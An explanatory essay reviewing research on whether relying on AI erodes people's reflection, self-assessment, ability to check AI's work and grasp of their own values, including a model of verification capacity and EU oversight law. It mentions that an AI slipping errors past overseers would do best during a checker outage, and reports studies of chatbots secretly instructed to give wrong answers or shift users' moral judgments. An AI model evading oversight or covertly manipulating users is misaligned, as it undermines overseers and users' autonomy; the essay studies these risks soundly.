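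The same benefit may not extend to harder writing. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps people need some expertise to see what makes a draft good when its strengths are less visible than bullet points. Lira and colleagues say that their results may not apply to mathematics or programming, and that people used their tool only once.

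### From formats to one's own views

An example can teach Ruth how to lay out a cover letter because the right layout is the same for thousands of applicants, but her reasons for wanting the job are particular to her. An AI could show her a good page of reflection by an imaginary engineer with an ageing parent. She might learn from it that such a page usually considers what the writer would regret or admits an unflattering motive, and she could then do the same for her own case. But the example can't include the fact that she was pleased before anyone mentioned the salary. In terms of the model, AI can improve r for the form of reflection, but the content still has to come from e.

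Lira and colleagues' result is therefore very weak evidence that AI phrasing leaves self-reflection unharmed. The fraction experiments don't apply neatly to self-reflection either, because Ruth won't lose the ability to want things when a model words an email for her. If anything carries over from Liu and colleagues, it is more likely to be the tendency to give up. Ruth's first answer in the notebook was "because of the money", and she got further only by staying with the question. Someone used to getting a polished answer in four seconds might stop there. This is a guess, since nobody has measured whether people abandon questions about themselves sooner after using AI.

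*Moving Beyond Review* (Neshaei, Davis and Käser, 2026) comes closest to testing reflection after the AI is removed. In the study, 93 trainee medical assistants in Switzerland wrote about situations at work. Before writing one of these pieces, some trainees answered a chatbot's questions about what had happened and why, and the chatbot collected their main points in a sidebar. The others answered the same questions in text boxes. The chatbot group wrote deeper and better-structured reflections, but their advantage shrank when everyone wrote another piece without this help up to a week later.

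This is mildly reassuring, since the trainees with the chatbot didn't end up worse off. But both groups answered questions and wrote their own text, so the experiment didn't test the effect of letting AI do the wording. It also measured depth with a checklist, which gave points for things such as discussing causes, mentioning a similar situation, or planning to act differently. So a trainee could get full marks even if her explanation of her own behaviour was completely wrong.

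### Guessing one's own score

Even if AI leaves people's abilities intact, it might give them a false idea of those abilities. Psychologists use the term metacognition for knowledge of one's own thinking, including how well one has done at a task. In the best-known experiment on this, *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 Americans worked on 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and had to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem. On average, they solved 13 but thought they had solved about 17.

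That result has been widely cited as evidence that AI makes people overconfident. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, writes that the assistance appears to have created "an illusion of competence". But everyone in this experiment used AI. Fernandes and colleagues compared them with 3,543 people who had taken the test unaided in an earlier study. Those people showed less bias, but a comparison across two studies is weak evidence.

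They then ran a second experiment with its own unaided group and promised participants a bonus for judging their scores accurately. On average, the 245 people with ChatGPT solved 13.3 problems and thought they had solved 17.1, while the 207 people without it solved 9.7 and thought they had solved 13.6. Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four problems. Dolan's article describes the unaided group but doesn't mention that it overestimated by just as much.

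Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, but they were poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, with or without ChatGPT. Between one right and one wrong answer from the same person, confidence was higher for the right one about 62 percent of the time with ChatGPT and 61 percent without it, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The experiment therefore shows that AI raised people's scores without making them better at judging those scores. It doesn't show that AI made them worse at it. The size of their error also depended on the model. GPT-4o averaged only 13.7 of 20 when it took the test alone, and most participants said they trusted it heavily. If they had trusted a stronger model as much, their scores would have been higher and their errors smaller, even though they wouldn't have monitored themselves more carefully.

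In the first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues asked people how many problems they would solve without AI. The average answer was 11.6 both before the test and after 20 problems with ChatGPT. Unaided people in the older sample had solved 9.5. So participants somewhat overestimated themselves from the start, and an average of 42 minutes with the assistant didn't change that. They apparently judged their own ability separately from what they could do with ChatGPT.

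People who said they understood AI better didn't judge their scores more accurately. They were more confident and overestimated slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both experiments, which accounts for around 4 percent of the differences between people. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI may strengthen people's tendency to think they are better than average. The correlation could also be an artefact of measuring knowledge by self-report, since a person who rates her grasp of AI generously will probably rate her logic score generously too. Even real expertise wouldn't obviously help, because someone who knows how a language model predicts text still has to work through a logic problem to tell whether the model's answer is right.

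Other experiments give mixed results on whether using AI makes people overestimate their abilities. Maier and colleagues compared people's predicted scores with their actual scores and found no significant differences between those who had practised with AI and those who had not. Lira and colleagues' participants learned more with AI but didn't rate their writing any higher, so they showed no false sense of mastery. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students who had been allowed to use AI estimated its effect on their test scores fairly accurately, while students who had not been allowed to use it overestimated how much it would have helped. By contrast, Bastani and colleagues' students did worse on an exam after unrestricted practice with GPT-4 and, according to Maier and colleagues, didn't realise it.

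### Why the surveys can't settle it

Much of the public worry about AI and critical thinking comes from surveys. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), by Lee and colleagues, surveyed 319 people who use AI in office and professional work. Those with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically while using it. Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025) linked frequent use of AI tools to weaker critical thinking and to more cognitive offloading, which means using an outside aid to do part of a mental task. The student survey by Choudhuri and colleagues linked trust in AI and routine use to less reported reflection. To the researchers' surprise, students who were keen on technology, comfortable with risk and confident with computers were more prone to this.

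None of these can show that AI caused the difference, since people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more. People also choose AI for tasks that don't deserve much thought, and thinking less about those tasks is sensible. When the same person reports both her AI use and her thinking, her self-image affects both answers. Someone who prides herself on being thorough will tend to say that she reflects a great deal and rarely relies on a chatbot. Choudhuri and colleagues' statistical model has arrows running from trust to use to thinking, but the researchers drew them from theory before fitting the model, and answers collected at a single time can't show which way the arrows should point.

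Thinking less about a task is different from being less able to think. An office worker who says she put less effort into checking a summary is describing only her effort on that summary. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* notes that Lee and colleagues' results describe people's experiences and don't demonstrate any loss of skill. The MIT essay study of 54 people didn't demonstrate such a loss either, though people often cite it alongside these surveys as if it did.

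### A paper under investigation

Findings about AI and the brain can also spread before they are properly checked. In April 2026 the journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* published a paper by Sarah Baldeo, the founder of a consulting firm, on 1,923 adults who did work-like tasks with AI. The journal's publisher, the American Psychological Association, issued a press release about the paper, and *Time* covered it. By June the journal was investigating the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI*.

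Sandra Grinschgl, a psychologist at the University of Bern, had noticed that the bars in one chart didn't match their labels. She and two colleagues then went through the paper with a checklist for assessing whether research is trustworthy, and concluded that some of the reported results looked mathematically impossible. They also doubted that an online study could have recruited some 600 senior leaders and executives. Other readers found that the paper cited an article that doesn't exist. It also had no statement of ethics approval.

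Baldeo has answered some of this. She gave the journal proof of approval from a Canadian ethics board, called the chart a rendering error and supplied a corrected version, and said the missing reference was to a different article by the same first author. The journal had not announced a conclusion when Retraction Watch reported on the case, so it would be wrong either to treat the paper as discredited or to rely on it.

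One criticism doesn't depend on how the investigation ends. The paper's title refers to cognitive harm and to executive function, the mental control people use to plan and stay on task, but the study measured how confident people were and how much they relied on AI. Baldeo says the study makes no claim about causes or cognitive decline, and has written elsewhere that generative AI is not destroying anyone's brain.

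## Whether people stay able to check AI's work

Engineers who automate a process usually keep a person in charge in case something goes wrong. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with this arrangement that became known as the irony of automation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) restate it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*: the more a system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness decline, so she is least ready to step in when it matters most. This could easily arise in Ruth's profession. If software checks her firm's load calculations for five years and hardly ever makes a mistake, she will have done very few by hand when it finally misses an error.

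### Colonoscopies with and without AI

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres started using such software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these procedures before the software was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, that the study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 doctors. Given these figures, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points.

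The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the software arrived, from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń's team told The Hospitalist that every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. They took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. But centres with unusually good figures in one period tend to have more ordinary ones in the next, even if nothing else changes.

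A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
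|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first period and the last. They think the two studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might therefore wear off after doctors stop using AI. The Polish doctors may also have kept their skill but got into the habit of waiting for the software to point things out.

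The Norwegian trial isn't conclusive either. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their ordinary improvement over two years could have hidden a loss.

### From writing less to overseeing badly

People who worry that AI phrasing will weaken oversight have to connect an everyday habit to a problem in hospitals and engineering firms. They argue that people who let AI choose their words get less practice in reasoning, so they spot fewer errors and therefore oversee AI badly.

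| Step in the argument | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Letting AI phrase things reduces practice in reasoning | Writers with AI suggestions spent time judging them and probably planned less | Judging suggestions may itself be practice |
| Less practice weakens error detection | Colonoscopy results, which conflict, and studies of pilots | Few studies cover errors in arguments |
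| Weaker detection weakens oversight | Follows directly if one person makes the final check | Other people or tools may catch the error |

The first step is the least certain. The writers in Bhat and colleagues' study spent some of their time judging suggestions, and judging someone else's sentences is much of what an overseer does. The students in Anders and Dux Speltz's course described doing a great deal of it. A person who accepts any suggestion that doesn't contradict what she planned to say gets poor practice at judging, but so does a person who writes unaided and never rereads.

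For the second step, the studies of pilots are more useful than the colonoscopy studies. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying practice predicted how precisely they could land by hand better than total flying experience did. Another study found that pilots who relied on automation kept their physical control of the aircraft better than the thinking that manual flight requires. This finding comes closest to the worry about reasoning. But a pilot who stops flying by hand loses practice at the task she may have to take over, while Ruth would keep practicing hers if a model worded her emails and she still checked load calculations herself.

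Even if every step holds, the effect can shrink from one step to the next. Suppose that a person who lets AI word most of her writing gets 0.4 standard deviations less practice in reasoning, and that each standard deviation of practice improves error detection by 0.3 standard deviations. Her error detection would fall by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group for a good chance of detecting a difference that small. Nobody has yet run the whole experiment, which would have to change how people write and then, months later, count the AI errors they catch.

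### Following an AI that is wrong

A person can also miss an error that she would have spotted if she had looked for it. In three experiments with 1,372 participants, Shaw and Nave measured how often this happens (*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 2026 preprint). Every participant worked on seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

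In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was programmed to be correct and 31.5 percent when it was programmed to be wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident than those working alone, at 77 compared with 65 on a 100-point scale, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

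When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8 percent of the time. That figure makes the chatbot look more harmful than it was, because many of them would have given the obvious answer anyway. A better estimate starts from how often they consulted it, which was on 52.8 percent of the puzzles where it was wrong. If they did as well as the people working alone on the other 47.2 percent, their accuracy x on the puzzles where they asked for help satisfies

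$$0.472 \times 45.8 + 0.528\,x = 31.5$$

so x is about 19 percent. By this estimate, consulting the chatbot turned about 27 of every 100 answers from right to wrong.

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. They gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them right after each puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent among participants without payment or feedback. Many people could evidently spot the errors once they had a reason to try, but the group with payment and feedback still accepted more than half of them. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of learning that the chatbot made mistakes.

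Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, though it is not always as bad as the name suggests. Checking every answer from a tool that is nearly always right would waste a lot of time, and participants without feedback had no easy way of knowing that this one was so unreliable. Shaw told PsyPost that the important thing is knowing when AI is helping someone think and when it is doing the thinking for them. The experiments also lasted only one session, so they show that people often fail to check an AI's answers but do not show that using AI has made people less able to check them.

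### How a better checker can leave people less prepared

Gan and Gan's paper deals with that ability, which they call verification capacity: how well people can detect a specified error without the automated checker. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They start from a simple piece of accounting, in which future capacity is whatever survives of current capacity plus whatever new practice and training have begun to contribute:

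$$K_{t+1} = qK_t + u_t$$

Here K is capacity, q is the share of it that survives from one period to the next, and u is the newly effective practice and training. An organisation has to pay for u because staff who practise checking by hand work more slowly than staff who let the software do it.

To see how much an organisation would choose to pay, Gan and Gan built a model in which evidence from different sources adds up. With their illustrative numbers, the share of errors detected is

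$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{0.25 + K + C} - 1.645\right)$$

The 0.25 is what people could notice without special training, K is their trained skill, and C is what the automated checker contributes. The 1.645 sets the share of good work that reviewers wrongly reject at 5 percent. Without such a limit, they could catch every error by rejecting everything. Gan and Gan compared organisations with different checkers. Each organisation chose the amount of practice and training that minimised its total costs, including all the harm from errors it missed.

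| | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's contribution (C) | 2.25 | 16 |
| Skill the organisation keeps (K) | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected ten periods later | 77.8% | 71.5% |

The formula gives these figures. For example, when the stronger checker fails, C drops to zero, which leaves 0.25 + 0.48 = 0.73. The square root of 0.73 is 0.854, and Φ(0.854 − 1.645) is about 0.215.

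It also explains why the organisation lets its skill decline. While the stronger checker works, raising K from 0.48 to 5.12 would increase detection only from 99.3 to about 99.9 percent, which hardly justifies all that practice. Without the checker, the same increase in K would raise detection from 21.5 to 75.0 percent.

Everyone in this model is diligent and plans ahead, and the organisation knows that skill fades and that the checker will sometimes fail. Over a long run of good and bad periods, it misses 8.8 percent of errors with the stronger checker and 15.0 percent with the weaker one, so the stronger checker is the better choice for most purposes. But at the start of an outage, 78.5 percent of errors get through. An attacker who could choose the moment would wait until then, and an AI system trying to slip something past its overseers would also do best then.

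Two remedies cost little in the illustration. The first is a rule that the organisation must be able to catch at least half of all errors during any outage. This raises its costs by about 15 percent with the stronger checker and not at all with the weaker one. The second is for reviewers to become more suspicious during an outage. If they rejected 20 percent of good work instead of 5 percent, they would catch 50.6 percent of errors at the start instead of 21.5 percent.

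Gan and Gan present these simulated numbers as an illustration. The result depends on a better checker making human skill less valuable. Some tools make human skill more valuable, because it takes an expert to interpret what they find, so an organisation with a better tool would have more reason to train people. Gan and Gan also assume that skill fades without practice, which the Polish and Norwegian results leave in doubt.

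### Why a promise to retrain isn't enough

An organisation that accepts the loss of skill and plans to retrain people when its checker fails must rely on its existing staff until the training helps, as Gan and Gan show with a small example. Suppose catching a certain error takes a capacity of 1, people lose 10 percent of their capacity each period, and training that begins when the checker fails takes four periods to start helping. The existing staff must then cover the first decision and the three after it.

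| Capacity at the start | First decision | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| 1.372 | 1.372 | 1.235 | 1.111 | 1.000 |

Staff who are only just good enough at the start fall below the standard by the second decision. To last until the fourth, they need

$$\frac{1}{0.9^3} = \frac{1}{0.729} \approx 1.372$$

or about 37 percent more than the task itself demands. The exponent is 3 because capacity shrinks three times before the fourth decision, and by the fifth the new training has arrived. The reserve grows quickly if skill fades faster. At a loss of 20 percent per period, the organisation would need 1/0.8³, or about 1.95, nearly twice the standard. It would need less if the outage ended early, if other trained people were already on their way, or if checking by hand during the outage kept everyone's skills up.

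Some industries already require people to stay in practice. According to Gan and Gan, American rules require a reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. These rules don't measure how many errors a person would catch. Gan and Gan propose testing that by planting known errors in otherwise correct work and counting how many of them reviewers find without the checker. A firm could test Ruth's colleagues this way every year and compare the results with how much checking each of them still did by hand.

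### Whether human judgment still adds anything

Keeping people in practice makes sense only if they catch things AI misses, and sometimes they don't. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so the doctors who had access to it would have done better, on average, by copying its answers.

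Two benchmarks published in 2026 suggest where people still have an advantage. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers rated the proposals, and each model had to say which of two the researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, while another researcher would agree on an estimated 77 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, and with so few pairs the model's result is hard to distinguish from guessing.

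The human advantage on TASTE has limits too. The researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time at first. Agreement rose to 68 percent after they discussed their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues dropped every judgment the researchers weren't strongly confident about. The 77 percent applies to an even more selective set, in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, who could all be wrong about which research would succeed. Baig and colleagues report in the full paper that the model did better when it thought for longer, rising from 48 percent at its lowest effort setting to 60 percent at its highest.

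Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found the reverse for a different part of research, choosing which experiments to run. A model or a human expert chose experiments to answer a fixed question, and a separate AI wrote the code. On eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best of the experts while using less than half as much computing for its experiments. Its estimated efficiency was 2.3 times the experts', with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37, so it was probably ahead, but by an uncertain amount. The result fits a wider trend, in which the best models' efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025, although their final scores rose much more slowly.

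The two results are compatible because the tasks give different feedback. A model choosing experiments can adjust after each result, while a model judging a proposal has to predict how useful the research would be before anyone has done it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts also judged AI research proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers when neither matched the direction a field later took.

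So people's judgment currently seems to add most where nobody can quickly score the answer. This complicates the design of oversight, because these are also the cases where it is hardest to prove that the person was right. People may not keep this advantage, but even a model that judged research proposals perfectly would still need someone to decide what the research is for.

A person who is less accurate than an AI can still be a useful check on it if she makes different mistakes. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 5 of every 100 errors in a set of designs. If Ruth works separately and catches 60 percent of the errors the AI missed, she finds 3 and 2 get through. If she reads the AI's verdict first and rejects wrong verdicts only 20 percent of the time, as Shaw and Nave's participants did without payment or feedback, she finds 1 and 4 get through. Both results are optimistic, because the errors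 an AI misses will often be hard for her too, but the difference between them matters more. That difference is a reason for an overseer to write her own assessment before she reads the model's, even if her prose is worse.

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the system's output, override it and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how these people should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

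Knowing about automation bias may not protect overseers much. Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning writers about biased suggestions didn't reduce the suggestions' effect on their opinions. Mitchell and colleagues say that people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions eventually stop reading what they approve. They argue that overseeing AI therefore weakens the abilities it requires. Their evidence for approval fatigue is more convincing than their evidence for lasting damage to those abilities, which includes the MIT essay study and its brain recordings.

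These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Regulators could use the extra time to require tests with planted errors, which would show whether an overseer can do what Article 14 assumes.

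### Whether institutions can do the checking

One objection is that society's ability to check AI's work doesn't depend on how ordinary people write their emails, just as keeping bridges standing doesn't require everyone to be good at structural engineering. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as something organisations spread across many people. In its hospital example, a radiologist corrects individual reports, a developer watches for a gradual decline in the system's accuracy, and a compliance officer can order the hospital to retrain the model. If the radiologist misses a problem, someone else may still notice it.

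AI can also help people check. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure of two radiologists reading each scan. The radiologists with AI support also had 44 percent less reading to do. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has a good second checker or can safely delay decisions until the first checker is working again.

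This is a strong objection to the last step of the argument from writing habits to oversight. A society in which most people had become careless readers could still oversee AI well if it trained enough specialists and tested them regularly. But it would need to plan for this, because the numbers of different kinds of specialist don't automatically grow at the same rate. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a large AI conference. Between 2024 and 2025, its submissions rose by about 60 percent and its list of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews against each other, rose by only 32 percent, so the average load per chair rose from 11.6 papers to 14.1.

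A second AI checker may not help if it shares the first one's mistakes, for example because both rely on the same faulty reference. Someone also has to notice when a checker fails. Sánchez describes software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. The software distinguished patients who developed sepsis from those who didn't only 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and the staff using it hadn't noticed the problem. This supports the institutional view, because independent researchers found what individual doctors had missed, but those researchers had to be able to judge the software without relying on it.

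Institutions also check only the work they are responsible for. If an AI makes a mistake in a design for Ruth's firm, a colleague, a second program or a building inspector may find it. But if an AI writes that her father is "a real consideration" while ranking him below the job, no one but Ruth can correct it.

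## Whether people stay able to disagree with AI about values

Ruth can show a colleague the line where a load calculation goes wrong, but when she objects that a model has ranked her father below a job, she can point only to what she cares about. That objection depends on preference-setting, or deciding what one wants and what counts as success. People would need this ability even if AI never made a factual mistake, because it could still pursue the wrong aim.

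Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, expect people to get worse at checking AI's output without practice, but describe preference-setting as "not obviously erodible by offloading". If they are right, someone who let AI word her letters for ten years could become bad at checking its output and still know what she wants.

### Whether AI can wear away a preference

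Ruth doesn't need practice to want to live near her father, as a pilot does to land an aircraft. The evidence on earlier tools is also reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. But a calculator doesn't suggest a purpose for the calculation. Margondai and colleagues point out that older tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts, while generative AI takes over the composing as well. They treat the idea that this makes AI more harmful as an untested hypothesis.

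That hypothesis doesn't fit well with their optimism about preferences. It takes skill to work out which of several wants matters most in a new situation, and to state it precisely enough for somebody else to act on, even though having a want takes none. Ruth may have wanted for years to stop asking permission, but she couldn't weigh that against her father's needs, or tell anyone about it, until she found a way to describe it.

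Nobody seems to have tested whether these skills decline. Researchers could randomly assign people to plan things either in their own words or in an AI's for several months. Everyone would then write instructions for an assistant without help, and later say how closely the results matched what they had wanted.

More evidence that a chatbot can change people's preferences comes from *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026). In this study, 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their judgments. Their judgments became stricter or more lenient, depending on the instructions, with effects between d = 0.74 and 1.58. Their judgments didn't change on scenarios they discussed with a neutral chatbot. Participants didn't realise that the first chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they found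 both chatbots equally likable and convincing.

Two weeks later the effects had grown, to between 1.04 and 2.07. This is surprising, because in larger experiments on political persuasion most of the effect had faded after a month. The study had only 53 participants, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on the result. The shift didn't extend to participants' views on punishment, so they may have changed their ratings more than their wider moral outlook.

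*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) used 18 moral dilemmas and found that AI recommendations given with reasons influenced people about as much as human social pressure did, while recommendations without reasons influenced them less. Participants apparently responded to the arguments as well as to the fact that an AI had made a recommendation, and it is normal to change one's mind after hearing reasons.

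Both experiments show a problem that Margondai and colleagues' distinction doesn't cover. Ruth could keep every skill she needs to state what she wants, and use those skills to state a preference that a model's output had persuaded her to adopt. Neither experiment shows that people became less able to form preferences.

### What 1.5 million conversations showed

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this outside the laboratory. It analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

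They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into putting economic needs above the environment when she believes the opposite. Or she might understand the facts and care about the forest, but run short of time and submit an AI-written public comment that misstates her position.

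Researchers usually can't tell a person's real values from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. They looked separately for signs that distortion had happened, such as regret.

| Kind of distortion | What creates the potential for it | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms something false or doubtful | 0.048% |
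| Value judgments | The user asks the AI to decide what is right or who is good | None detected |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions or messages that involve her values | 0.018% |

Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in only 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgments and actions was rarer, but above one in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

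Personal subjects carried much more risk. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The share was about 5 percent for health and for society and culture, and below 1 percent for software development, which made up roughly 40 percent of all use.

A language model did the rating, and more than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels, from none to severe, so the rates are best read as rough estimates.

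The cases most relevant to AI phrasing are those in which users acted on what the AI wrote. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest. Claude wrote complete messages, including emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before sending them. Users appeared to send the messages with few or no changes. Some later came back with regrets, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

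These people had sent messages that they later felt didn't represent them. But many of the messages had led to rejection, arguments or being blocked, and people also disown messages they wrote themselves when those go badly. Someone who won back a partner with an AI-written message might never ask whether it sounded like her.

Sharma and colleagues' figure of 8 percent for conversations about relationships covers those in which AI could distort the person's values, whether or not it did. They compare this potential to the position of a doctor, who could override a patient's wishes but may serve the patient well. Their counts of actual distortion are probably too low, because they looked at one conversation at a time and many people who regret a message never tell the chatbot.

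Value judgments are the hardest to assess. Users often asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and they rarely argued with the answer. Sharma and colleagues still found no confirmed case in this sample of a person adopting a judgment that conflicted with their own values. But their method relied on people recognising the problem, so it would miss anyone who had fully accepted the AI's verdict. The result therefore leaves open how often people adopt such judgments.

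Sharma and colleagues also hold that losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, sense what matters to them, or act on it. By their definition, a sailor who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered. Likewise, Ruth could forget how to write an elegant cover letter without losing any power. It would be more serious if she failed to notice that the phrase "a real consideration" puts her father second.

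### When approval comes back as evidence

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true for all three kinds of distortion.

The pattern changed when there were signs that distortion had actually happened. Approval was then well below average for actions and value judgments, presumably because those signs often included regret. But it stayed above average among people who had come to believe something false with Claude's help.

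These ratings matter because developers train models partly on human approval. Typically they collect people's choices between possible answers, train a second model to predict those choices, and use its predictions to reward the chatbot. If a chatbot has already partly shaped what people approve of, the developer may still count their approval as independent evidence of what people want.

Suppose a model tells thousands of users that moving away from an ageing parent is healthy. Some come to agree and later rate similar answers highly. The developer trains the next model on those ratings, so it gives this advice more confidently. Ruth then reads the advice and assumes it comes from a neutral source that has learned from everybody.

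Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worked out when such a loop would take over. In their model, a group of people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each person has her own observations, and she also learns from the AI, which learns from everyone. People treat what the AI tells them as independent information, so they count their own views twice. If there are N − 1 people, the AI gives each person's view a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's view a weight of λ₂, the group settles on a confident false belief when

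$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The weight on each individual may shrink as the group grows, so a chatbot with millions of users won't necessarily produce false beliefs. Qiu and colleagues also note that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion work against false beliefs.

Their model assumes that a true answer exists and that everyone can observe it, at least imperfectly. For a question of values, the nearest equivalent is a person's own sense of what matters before she asks the AI. Fact-checking can't replace that sense. If people consult the AI first, their answers contain less independent information for the next AI model to learn from.

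The evidence that such a loop already operates is mixed. Qiu and colleagues simulated it by having a language model play 100 people, who ended up near one extreme on each of four political topics. But *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that such simulated groups agree more than the human groups they imitate.

Qiu and colleagues also examined about 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models over a year. The moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages became less diverse among those using GPT-4 and more diverse among those using GPT-3.5. By the researchers' main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards after each of three model updates. They say they don't know why. The ideas people bring to a chatbot are also only a rough guide to what those people believe.

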